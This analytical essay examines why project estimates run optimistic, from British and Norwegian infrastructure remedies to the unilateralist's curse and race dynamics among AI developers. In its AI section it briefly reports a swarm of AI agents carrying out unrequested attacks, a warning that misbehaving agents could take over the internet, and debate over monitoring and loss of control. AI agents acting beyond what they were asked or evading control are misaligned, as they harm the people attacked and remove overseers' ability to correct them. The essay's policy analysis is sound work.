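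Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that forecast benefit-cost ratios are typically between 50 and 200 per cent too high, depending on the type of project. A rough calculation from the averages in their table, dividing the ratio of actual to estimated costs by the same ratio for benefits, suggests that the forecasts were about 29 per cent too high for roads, 112 per cent for railways and 120 per cent for dams. These figures may differ from theirs partly because the average of many ratios is not the same as the ratio of two averages. But roads make up more than half of the projects with cost data, so the typical project was probably nearer the low end of these estimates.

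They call the usual cost-benefit analysis "worse than worthless" because it gives decision-makers false confidence. Eliasson and Fosgerau disagree. In their simulation, the 100 projects with the highest estimated benefit-cost ratios were much better on average than 100 projects picked at random, even when the estimates were very noisy.

Both can be right, because estimates can rank projects usefully while overstating what each will return. Rankings are less reliable across different types of project. Suppose a ministry compares a railway and a road, each forecast to return £2 for every pound spent. If both have the average errors for their type, the railway will return about 94 pence per pound and the road about £1.55.

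## Do the two explanations call for different remedies?

If a ministry knows that its railways exceed their cost estimates by more than its roads do, it can add a larger percentage to each railway's estimate before comparing railways with roads. Planners call this percentage an *uplift*, and several governments use one. Much of its appeal is that a ministry can calculate it without knowing the reason past estimates were too low. But whether it leads to better choices depends on why the estimates were too low, as do the effects of the other remedies.

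### Where uplifts come from

Uplifts usually come from reference class forecasting. A planner collects finished projects of the same kind, works out how far each one overran, and finds the percentage that would have covered the overrun in a chosen share of them. For example, if half of past bypasses overran by less than 15 per cent, adding 15 per cent gives a new bypass an even chance of staying within budget. Planners call a budget with an even chance P50 and one with a 70 per cent chance P70.

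Britain made the method compulsory for large projects in 2003, as Park (2021) reports in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*. The Treasury says it is correcting for optimism bias, which it defines as the extent to which actual costs and durations exceed the estimates. By that definition, even an overrun that came entirely from selection would count as optimism bias.

Flyvbjerg wrote in 2006 that the method has little potential where promoters understate costs on purpose. Kahneman disagreed, telling Park in 2015 that it reduces deliberate bias too, as long as an independent agency does the checking, because the forecast rests on past results. His argument is good for a forecast that starts from what similar projects cost, but weaker for an uplift, which starts from the promoter's own figure. A promoter who knows that the ministry will add 20 per cent can submit an estimate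 a sixth lower, and the uplifted figure will equal the estimate they would otherwise have submitted.

### Four roads to choose from

Suppose a ministry is considering four roads, each with benefits of £110 million, and can build two. Roads of this kind cost £120 million on average, with a standard deviation of £20 million. Engineers have surveyed the routes of two of them, so the noise in their cost estimates has a standard deviation of only £10 million. The other two are still sketches, and the noise in their estimates has a standard deviation of £40 million. The shrinkage formula therefore gives the surveyed roads' estimates a weight of 0.8 and the sketched roads' estimates a weight of 0.2.

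| Road | Basis of estimate | Estimated cost (£m) | With a 20% uplift (£m) | After shrinkage (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Sketch | 80 | 96 | 112 |
| South | Survey | 100 | 120 | 104 |
| East | Survey | 105 | 126 | 108 |
| West | Sketch | 130 | 156 | 122 |

If the ministry takes the lowest estimates, it will build North and South and budget £180 million. The shrunk figures are what roads with these estimates cost on average, so the ministry should expect to pay £216 million, an overrun of 20 per cent. A 20 per cent uplift would correct the budget. But it raises every estimate in the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change and the ministry still builds North and South. If it chose by the shrunk figures, it would build South and East instead, at an expected cost of £212 million.

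The uplift gets the total right only because it leaves North's estimate £16 million too low and makes South's £16 million too high. These errors would matter more if the ministry could build every road that costs less than its benefits. Using the uplifted figures, it would then build only North, which is expected to cost more than its benefits, and reject South and East, which are both expected to cost less than theirs.

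The result reverses if the cause is shared optimism. Suppose the estimates contain no noise, but every road costs 20 per cent more than its estimate. The uplifted column is then correct for all four roads, including the two that the ministry rejects. Shrinkage changes nothing, because without noise the formula gives each estimate its full weight. A ministry that mistook the shared error for noise and used the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would build South and East for £246 million when it could have built North and South for £216 million.

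Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that uplifts can improve the choice of projects if planners know in advance that some classes have larger errors than others. An uplift of 40 per cent for sketches and 4 per cent for surveyed routes would rank the four roads in the same order as shrinkage. It would still overstate the cost of West, at £182 million instead of £122 million, because an uplift raises every estimate while shrinkage lowers those above the class average.

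### British projects before and after 2003

Park tested how the method had worked on 39 large British transport projects that the government approved after 2003 and that were finished before 2019. They overran by 5 per cent on average, and 62 per cent came in within budget, against a target of 50 per cent. A review that the Treasury commissioned in 2002 had found an average overrun of 38 per cent across 50 large public projects from the previous 20 years. Overruns among the 39 varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points, but the fall in the average is still too large to be chance.

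Bigger budgets explain part of the fall in overruns. If a road is estimated at £100 million and costs £138 million, a 38 per cent uplift removes the overrun without changing the road's cost. A fall in overruns therefore helps budget planners, but it doesn't show that the government chose better projects or that individual estimates became more accurate. The new projects ranged from 58 per cent below budget to 176 per cent above it. The extra money may also have raised some costs, since managers are more likely to spend an allowance they have than one they would have to ask for.

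The two groups also contain different kinds of projects, since 35 of the 39 new ones were roads, while the earlier review covered large public procurement in general. The government had not kept the records of the earlier projects, so Park had to accept the 38 per cent figure without checking it. The new figures count only cost increases after a project was fully designed, and leave out cancelled projects.

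To allow for other changes over the period, such as better construction techniques, Park also looked at 68 large projects in the United States, where planners did not use the method. These overran by 8 per cent on average, and 53 per cent stayed within budget, although their budgets were meant to be enough 70 per cent of the time. After Park adjusted the British budgets to the same 70 per cent standard, the projects came in 5 per cent under budget on average.

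The gap between the two countries is therefore about 12 points, little more than a third of the 33-point fall in the before-and-after comparison. Park reports that a gap this large in Britain's favour would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. Counting gaps in either direction, the figure is about 6 per cent. There are also no American figures from before 2003, so British estimates may already have been better than American ones. The method probably helped, but by less than 33 points.

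Park concludes that reference class forecasting corrects deliberate understatement as well as honest optimism. The results can't show this, because an uplift based on past overruns removes the average overrun whatever caused it, including selection.

### A higher bar

When a ministry decides on each project separately, deducting the same amount from every estimate amounts to raising the minimum estimate it accepts. In the yes-or-no example, the ministry accepted every project with an estimate above zero and overestimated the accepted projects by 0.56 on average. If it blames optimism and deducts 0.56 from all future estimates before deciding, it will accept only projects with original estimates above 0.56.

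| | Bar at 0 | Bar at 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of projects accepted | 50% | 34% |
| Average original estimate of accepted projects | 1.13 | 1.51 |
| Average true value of accepted projects | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Average error in the original estimates | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Total true value per 100 candidates | 28 | 26 |

Raising the bar increases both the average true value of the selected projects and the average overestimate, because an estimate is high partly because the project is good and partly by luck. Eliasson and Fosgerau warn that a government that raises its bar to reduce overruns will therefore tend to see larger ones.

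Here the higher bar is a mistake because it leads the ministry to turn down many projects worth a little more than nothing. The accepted projects are better on average, but their total value is lower. The corrected forecasts are also still too high, by 0.19 on average, because the deduction doesn't remove the selection effect. The deduction would have been exactly right if shared optimism had raised every estimate by 0.56.

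Rasmusen's rule for managers implies that selection alone justifies a higher bar only if the typical candidate is worse than doing nothing. If promoters are inflating their figures, a higher bar will keep some of them out, but others will inflate their figures more.

### Outside review in Norway

Outside review is an obvious remedy for optimism and misrepresentation, because the reviewer has no attachment to the project and nothing to gain from its approval. It also helps with selection, because a second team makes different errors. If the ministry in the yes-or-no example averages two independent estimates of each project before deciding, the average error among accepted projects falls from 0.56 to 0.33, and their average true value rises from 0.56 to 0.65. But review can't correct an error that both teams share, such as a wrong concrete price taken from the same list.

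Norway has required such reviews since 2000 for nearly all large public projects, originally those estimated to cost more than 500 million kroner (about €60 million). Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015) describe the system in *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns*. The finance ministry picks consultants who have had no part in the project to make their own cost estimate before Parliament votes. Parliament then sets a spending limit slightly below P85, the budget with an 85 per cent chance of being enough. The agency that builds the project works to a lower figure, usually around P50, and needs a ministry's consent to exceed it. This is meant to stop the agency from treating the reserve as money to spend.

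Odeck and colleagues compared 18 large road projects from before the reform with 22 from after it. Relative to the P85 budget, the average went from a 13 per cent overrun to an 11 per cent saving, and the share of projects that overran fell from 72 to 27 per cent.

Odeck and colleagues concluded that the reform had reduced overruns without making the estimates more accurate, because the average miss was about as large as before, but in the other direction. That seems too harsh, since a budget meant to be enough 85 per cent of the time should usually leave money over. The average is also a poor measure of the size of a typical miss, because overruns and savings cancel out. The standard deviation of the misses did fall, from 21.5 to 17.2 points. They also found that the consultants' estimates were more accurate than the road authorities' own.

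Small Norwegian road projects from the same years are a useful comparison because they did not need a review. Those below 50 million kroner overran by 11 per cent on average both before and after the reform, which supports the idea that the reviews made a difference. However, larger projects that were still below the review threshold seem to have improved too. The road authority was also reorganised during the period, and Odeck and colleagues cite an earlier study by Odeck which suggested that this might explain the improvement in larger projects.

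Later evidence is encouraging but lacks a comparison group. *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022) covers 96 Norwegian government projects that went through the system, and only about a quarter overran. An earlier review of 40 such projects, cited by Odeck and colleagues, found that final costs were spread evenly around the expected cost. Selection would produce this pattern if the consultants made fresh estimates after officials had chosen the project, and optimism would produce it if the consultants were less hopeful than the agency.

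### Checking again before it is too late

Eliasson argues that we don't need to know whether optimism, misrepresentation or selection caused an underestimate, because the remedy is the same. Governments should reconsider projects as they learn more about them and cancel those that turn out to be too expensive. In his view, uplifts can correct the budget on average, but the ministry may still be building the wrong projects.

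Eliasson suggests several ways to make cancelling easier. A government should plan more projects than it can afford and say publicly that it will drop some of them. It should also publish a list of projects that just missed the plan, so that people can see what the money from a cancelled project could pay for instead. Officials should stop calling projects "necessary", because that creates pressure to build them whatever they cost. These ideas are plausible, but he doesn't report a trial of them, and the Swedish government rarely uses its existing chances to stop a project. Planning extra projects also takes time and money, and by the time a new line is cancelled, local authorities may have approved housing that depends on it.

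Suppose that in the yes-or-no example, where selection is the only problem, the ministry accepts every project with an estimate above zero. It then commissions a second, independent estimate of each, just as noisy as the first, and cancels the project if the average of the two is below zero. It will cancel one accepted project in six. The average true value of the remaining projects will be 0.73 instead of 0.56, and their total true value per 100 candidates will rise from 28 to 30, if estimating and cancelling cost nothing. A second estimate will also catch many projects that were accepted because a promoter inflated the first one, as long as the second team is honest.

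Eliasson's proposal can work under either explanation when the new information doesn't have the same faults as the old. Trial drilling and contractors' bids can reveal a high cost no matter why the first estimate was low. His Swedish data support this, since estimates at the final go-ahead were close to the final cost on average.

If the second estimate has the same bias as the first, it won't correct that bias. Suppose there is no noise, but every estimator overrates every project by 1. The ministry will accept 84 per cent of the candidates, and four in ten of those will have negative value. A second estimate from an equally optimistic team will confirm them all. Flyvbjerg and colleagues insist for this reason that bias needs a different treatment from random error, and on this point they are right. The ministry could use past results to correct the second estimate, but it would need to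 know how large the shared bias is.

The cause also matters when two estimates disagree. Suppose the first estimate of a project is 1 and the second is −0.5. If both are unbiased and equally noisy, the ministry should go ahead, because projects with these two estimates are worth about 0.17 on average. It should not discount the first estimate merely because it led to the project's selection, since the formula already allows for luck. But if the first team was too optimistic by 1 and the second was not, the first estimate should have been 0, and the ministry should cancel, because such projects are worth about −0.17 on average. A rule of cancelling projects that turn out worse than estimated is therefore incomplete.

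Sometimes the important information arrives too late. Passenger numbers are known only after a line opens, when the money has been spent. Costs can also emerge during construction, when the ministry has to compare the benefits with only the remaining cost. High Speed Two can therefore be poor value as a whole and still worth finishing. A promoter who hides the true cost until construction is well under way will pass this test, so guarding against deliberate misrepresentation requires an early check that uses figures from someone other than the promoter.

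## What does each explanation say about the least worried AI developers?

If a company decides against building a dangerous AI system, a rival may build one instead, whereas a ministry that rejects a railway can be fairly sure that nobody will build it. If several companies could build such a system, the outcome depends on whichever of them takes the most favourable view, even if all the others disagree.

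Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the step is taken more often than it should be, because the actor who most overrates it decides. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. Many other people could have brought rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

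### Five developers and one dangerous system

Suppose five developers can each build a new AI system whose true value to the world, counting benefits and harms, is −1, so nobody should build it. Each developer cares only about the common good, makes her own unbiased estimate of the value, and builds the system if that estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. Bostrom and colleagues use the same case. We can calculate in three steps the chance that somebody builds the system.

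1. A developer wrongly favours building if her error is above 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time.
2. The chance that all five avoid this mistake is 0.84 multiplied by itself five times, or 42 per cent.
3. The chance that at least one of them builds the system is therefore 58 per cent.

The chance that at least one developer favours building would be 16 per cent with a single developer and 97 per cent with twenty. The highest of the five estimates averages 0.16, although the average across all five is −1. Developers who favour building expect a value of 0.53 on average, so they overestimate it by about 1.5, even though none of them is careless, selfish or optimistic by nature.

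Mistakes in the other direction do little damage. If the system were worth +1, each developer would wrongly reject it 16 per cent of the time, but the world would lose it only if all five rejected it, which would happen in about one in 10,000 cases.

Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the curse does not matter much in many fields. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule should usually pass it on even if it may have side effects, because many later stages exist to catch them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where disasters are rare but extreme, regulation is weak, and the technology is new, and he gives future AI as an example of all three. Rare disasters leave little data, so people have to rely on theoretical models, and their estimates differ more.

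The 58 per cent figure depends on the errors being independent. AI companies read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so they probably share many errors. If all five developers always made the same error, the chance would fall back to 16 per cent.

### Four accounts of a favourable estimate

A developer might worry less than others because noise lowered her estimate of the risk, because she started from a different prior, because she was hopeful by temperament before she entered the field, or because she became hopeful after she joined a company.

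| Why she is less worried | Her next judgement | Criticism and new evidence | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | No more hopeful than other people's | She moves towards the others when she learns their estimates | Little for the estimate, some for acting on it uncorrected |
| A different prior | Hopeful wherever the same belief matters | Argument hardly moves her, but a record of results would | Little for the belief, more for making others bear the risk |
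| A hopeful disposition that drew her to the work | Hopeful on most subjects, including unrelated ones | She moves, but remains more hopeful than she should be | Little for the temperament, more for a company that recruits for it and doesn't allow for it |
| Belief formed after joining | Hopeful about her own company's work, more sober about other companies' | She is stricter with unwelcome evidence than with welcome evidence | The most, because she could have seen that she had a stake |

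*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the curse to AI and warns that the least cautious actor may settle the outcome. If that actor's lack of caution comes only from noise, it should not last: a developer who wrongly favoured one system has a 16 per cent chance of favouring the next equally bad one. If some of her error recurs, as in the three-part model with standard deviations of 0.6 for disposition and 0.8 for noise, the chance is 32 per cent. If one company is always the boldest, noise is therefore probably not the only reason.

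However, a company may still be relying on one unlucky guess, for example about how hard it is to control a system more capable than its makers.

If the cause is noise, a developer should also change her mind when she discovers that no one else shares her estimate. Bostrom and colleagues cite Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people with the same prior can't go on disagreeing once they all know one another's estimates and know that the others are rational. AI developers and their critics have argued in public for years and still disagree. Either they have different priors, or some of them are not reasoning as the theorem requires.

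In Van den Steen's model, people with different priors can overrate what they choose even if they reason correctly. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, similarly thinks that people who consider AI risk extremely high and people who consider it medium-sized have different background models of the world.

AI developers may differ about whether careful work can make AI safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks that the danger depends on how developers build the systems, and that good choices can make it very small. Someone who doubts that developers know which choices are good could draw the opposite conclusion from the same test results.

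No record of results can settle this dispute for AI systems that far exceed human abilities, and the first clear result might be the catastrophe itself. Lesser events can still change people's minds. In his earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had become convinced that companies must improve their systems more slowly, partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out attacks that nobody asked for. He changed his mind about the right speed, but not about whether Anthropic should build AI. Either a firm prior or having a company to run would explain this.

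A developer is hard to blame for a prior that no evidence contradicts. But if she is wrong about AI, most of the people who suffer will never have agreed to rely on her prior. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it might be morally better to let everyone affected by a project vote on it. In their example, only three parties can carry out a project and two of them support it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it is harmful.

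The evidence for selection by temperament mostly concerns how fast people expect AI to progress. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to make AI their career, so experts probably underestimate how long human-level AI will take, apparently by decades. This doesn't show that they also underestimate the danger. Amodei, for example, is more worried because he expects rapid progress.

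Bostrom and colleagues describe a kind of selection that does apply to judgments of danger. Some people are unable to carry out a project only because they once judged it a bad idea and so never acquired the means. Anyone who thought advanced AI too dangerous to build had a reason not to found a company that builds it. Investors may add to this effect, because a fund that backs many start-ups can lose no more than it invests in each one, and so can back founders whose plans are unlikely to succeed.

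Selection also affects the critics, because people who were already worried about AI are more likely to spend their careers studying its dangers. So if developers are less worried than their critics, we can't tell from that alone which group is closer to the truth.

Armstrong gives an example of the fourth account from another field. When critics challenged experiments that could make flu viruses more dangerous, the researchers pointed to internal reviews, reviews by colleagues with similar priorities, and the general value of knowledge. They also defended their own line of work, which Armstrong thinks is natural and even obligatory in a competitive field. People can do all of this honestly, but if they half know that their case is weak and make it anyway, they are moving towards strategic misrepresentation.

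AI companies have large financial stakes too. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic has filed draft papers for a possible share sale and that Elon Musk's xAI has raised $20 billion, while Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both call for a slower pace. We can't tell from a stake alone which way it has biased someone's judgement. It could make a leader too reassuring, but it could also motivate a warning. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* notes that some readers took Amodei's warning for marketing ahead of the share sale.

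To separate the third and fourth accounts, researchers could ask people how dangerous they think AI is when they apply for a job, and again a few years later. If temperament drew them in, they should already be hopeful when they apply. If the job changed them, their worry should fall after they join, and perhaps rise again after they leave. The researchers would have to follow the same people, including those who resign, because when worried employees leave, the remaining staff become more hopeful on average even if nobody has changed their mind.

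Optimism makes the curse worse, but it can also lead developers to go ahead wrongly without it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, point out that if people tend to overestimate a project's value, even a single actor may wrongly go ahead. If all five developers also overrate the system by 1, each has a 50 per cent chance of favouring it, and the chance that at least one builds it rises from 58 to 97 per cent.

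### Are those who go ahead really the least worried?

In the discussion so far, the developer who goes ahead has also been the one who sees the least danger, but several leaders of AI companies don't fit this description. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the internet. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no company had solved AI alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. By late July, 1,134 people had signed a statement for employees of leading AI companies, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

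A common reason for continuing is that others would build AI anyway. In a 2015 email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two helped found OpenAI later that year. Amodei makes a similar argument about authoritarian states.

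The five-developer case leaves this reason out, because it assumes that the system is worth the same whoever builds it and compares building it with nobody building it. Suppose one developer correctly judges that the system is worth −1, but thinks a more careless rival would build a version worth −1.5. If she is sure that the rival will go ahead, building it first reduces the loss by 0.5. If she is unsure, she should build only if the chance that the rival goes ahead is more than two thirds. She can therefore be as worried as anyone and still take the most favourable view of building the system herself.

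She may then be wrong about how she compares with the rival, rather than about the danger of AI. She may overestimate how likely the rival is to go ahead, how careless it would be, or how careful she would be herself. All four accounts apply to these estimates too. Several companies may also each believe they are the safe exception, as entrepreneurs often seem to believe about their own businesses.

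The rival's choice may also depend on hers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most work at least as well as people.) Suppose the rival has a 50 per cent chance of going ahead if she holds back, but is certain to try if she doesn't. She should then base her decision on the 50 per cent. If she judged the rival by how hard it worked after she had begun, she would overestimate what it would have done without her.

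Amodei has reasons besides rivals to keep developing AI. In his November essay he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because AI has great benefits and partly because he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So he is very worried about AI in general but hopeful that careful developers can control it, and his decision to keep developing AI depends on that hope.

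A leader who continues only because of rivals should welcome a rule that binds everyone. Amodei has proposed legislation that would include limits on speed, and Altman has agreed that the industry needs to slow down. This is some evidence that they mean what they say, but leaders give up little by supporting a rule that governments are unlikely to adopt. Sacrifices that a company makes alone are better evidence. Musk also backed Amodei, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public.

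### Races in which nobody misjudges the danger

In some models by economists and philosophers, competition leads companies to take large risks even though they know exactly how large the risks are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions finishes first. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely a disaster is.

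The danger depends on how many teams there are and how much each dislikes the idea of a rival winning. Suppose skill varies as much as precautions can, no team knows its own skill or anyone else's, and each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. If the teams consider a rival's success only half as bad, the chance falls to zero with two teams and 60 per cent with five.

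The least cautious team wins here only when the teams are equally skilled, though people sometimes summarise such models as if it always won. When no team knows how skilled it is, all teams take the same precautions and the most skilled team wins. When each team knows only its own skill, more skilled teams take more precautions, so the winner is both the most skilled and the most cautious. The race is dangerous because it leads every team to take fewer precautions than it would alone.

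*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that fear of a shared catastrophe may have no effect on the decision to race. In the five-developer case, suppose a developer is certain that an equally careful rival will build the system if she doesn't. The world then gets a system worth −1 whatever she does, and it would still get the system if it were worth −100. Any small advantage from being first would lead her to build it, so the most worried developer and the least worried one behave alike.

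This result holds only if the rival is certain to go ahead and equally dangerous. If there is a good chance that the rival would hold back, her fear affects her decision again. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a related conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, though they don't claim that fear never matters. In their model, once the market exceeds a critical size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

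An experiment suggests that people take known risks when they are racing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed in pairs and chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more. They often chose the unsafe option, even in the version where their own risk could reach 90 per cent. But they were risking payoffs in a game, and might behave differently if they were also risking the lives of everyone they knew.

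A leader in such a race can't use an honest mistake about the danger as an excuse. She has to argue that holding back would have been worse. Whether that defence succeeds depends on what she had reason to believe about her rivals and whether she tried to reach an agreement with them.

### Which advice fits which cause

For each of six decision rules, the table gives the chance that at least one of the five developers builds the system worth −1. In the first column of results, the errors are only noise. In the second, every developer also overrates the system by 1, as they might if companies attract hopeful people or make them hopeful.

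| Rule | Noise only | Noise, and every developer too hopeful by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer follows her own estimate | 58% | 97% |
| One of the five, picked arbitrarily, decides for all | 16% | 50% |
| Each follows her own estimate, but one unbiased outsider can veto | 9% | 15% |
| Each builds only if her estimate is above 1.13 | 8% | 50% |
| A majority of the five decides | 3% | 50% |
| The average of the five estimates decides | 1% | 50% |

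A developer can use the threshold of 1.13 to discount her own favourable estimate. Bostrom and colleagues advise her to ask what the system is probably worth if hers is the highest estimate, just as a sensible bidder at an auction lowers her bid. If systems of this kind are worth zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1, they calculate that she should build only above 0.54 when there are two developers and above about 1 when there are four. The same formula gives 1.13 for five. Little is lost by this caution, because somebody would still build a system worth +1 about 95 per cent of the time.

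A developer can follow this rule without talking to anyone, but it helps much less if others ignore it. The chance that somebody builds the bad system falls from 58 to 51 per cent if one of the five developers adopts the rule, and to 21 per cent if four do. She also has to know roughly how many rivals she has and how noisy the estimates are, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage the calculation. Discounting doesn't help in a race, where she goes ahead for reasons other than her estimate of the danger.

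Pooling judgements works best when the problem is noise in people's estimates. It can also work between people with different priors, since a developer can accept a majority vote without changing her beliefs. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They give a precedent from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different sources, until they had discussed the dangers. The pause held until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines.

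In a race, however, some kinds of sharing are harmful. Armstrong and colleagues found that disaster is least likely when no team knows how skilled any team is. Companies should therefore share what they know about the dangers of their systems, but perhaps not how close they are to building the next one. Separating the two will often be difficult, because a report on what makes a system dangerous also reveals what it can do.

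Pooling estimates does not remove optimism that the estimators share, just as making a second estimate for a railway does not. In the second column of the table, only the outsider's veto brings the chance well below 50 per cent.

Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Altman has said OpenAI will do the same. These evaluators are meant to check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its systems, but they will have no veto. Their judgement also has to stay independent of the company, which may be hard if the company chooses them or if the people who apply are those who enjoy working with AI companies.

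The last option is to change who decides. Altman proposed a version of this before OpenAI existed, in a November 2015 email to Musk that OpenAI has published. He wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. A careful board can correct an overoptimistic chief executive, but it has no power over other companies, so the curse still operates among companies.

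A vote among the companies would bind them all, but people who never founded a company because they thought AI too dangerous would have no say. Bostrom and colleagues mention this problem and the opposite one of whether to give a vote to a party that intends to go ahead regardless. Outsiders with no stake in the technology could also vote, but they may lack information that the companies can't safely share.

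One could also object to deferring to a group at all. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their advice, since much progress came from people who acted against the majority. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and suggest that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. Armstrong's point about later safeguards is more useful here. Letting individuals try unpopular ideas works well when someone can stop or repair the failures, so a record of such cases is weak evidence about a technology whose worst failure might be permanent.

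Governments could decide for all the companies in a country, and a treaty could do so across countries, but whoever made those decisions wouldn't necessarily be more worried than the companies. According to Alberto, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping rejected Amodei's call to slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might accept a risk of more than 10 per cent of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

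## What is known about AI developers' own risk estimates?

Measuring how much an AI developer overestimates the safety of her work would require knowing both the risk she estimated when she decided to go ahead and the true risk. Nobody knows the true risk of a catastrophe, since none has happened and no earlier technology is similar enough to provide a base rate. Several developers have publicly estimated the risk, but usually long after they decided to go ahead.

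### What they say the odds are

In July 2023, Dario Amodei told Fortune (2023) that things would probably go really well, but that there was a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong. By September 2025, he saw a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). A year later, he no longer wanted to give a single figure. He told CNN that the chance was very low if the industry took the right path and could be higher than 10 per cent if it took the wrong one, according to the Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*.

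An overall risk estimate and separate estimates for the right and wrong paths can express the same belief. Suppose an AI company's leader thinks the chance of disaster is 2 per cent on the right path and 40 per cent on the wrong one. If his overall figure is 25 per cent, he gives the wrong path a chance of about 60 per cent. The separate estimates are more useful for deciding what to do, but they leave out how likely he thinks the right path is. A leader who is too hopeful about his own company's care, or about his rivals' willingness to cooperate, would overestimate that likelihood.

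Amodei's stated risk rose between 2023 and 2025, while his company was growing. If his stake had been making him more optimistic, one would expect his estimate to fall. But the two estimates describe different outcomes, things going "wrong" and things going "really, really badly", so the rise may only reflect the wording. A sceptic could also point out that he began to play down single-number estimates shortly before Anthropic planned to go public.

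Other developers gave figures after Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the reply of Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists two more estimates with their conditions. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (SMARTmania) summarises interviews with current and former AI lab staff, filmed by the non-profit Palisade Research. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks.

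| Who | Estimate | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Shendruk |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | SMARTmania |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction, no date given | Klainerman |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Klainerman |
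| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans within a decade | International Business Times |

These people disagree less than it appears, because Williams's 70 per cent applies only if nobody intervenes and Hubinger's figure covers only ten years. The disagreement is still large. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, gives second-hand estimates ranging from below 0.01 per cent for Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, to 99.9 per cent for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety.

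Shendruk objects that such percentages have no data behind them and only sound scientific. Hinton partly agrees. He said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. If he is right, people should give little weight to their own figure, whether high or low. The estimates would also be very noisy, which is when selection has the largest effect.

Public statements may also differ from private beliefs. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people read Hubinger's post either as a blunder or as marketing ahead of a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Coxon claimed instead that executives try to sound sensible in the press and express more fear in private. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Both exaggeration and understatement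 may occur, and the published figures don't show which is more common.

### What surveys of researchers add

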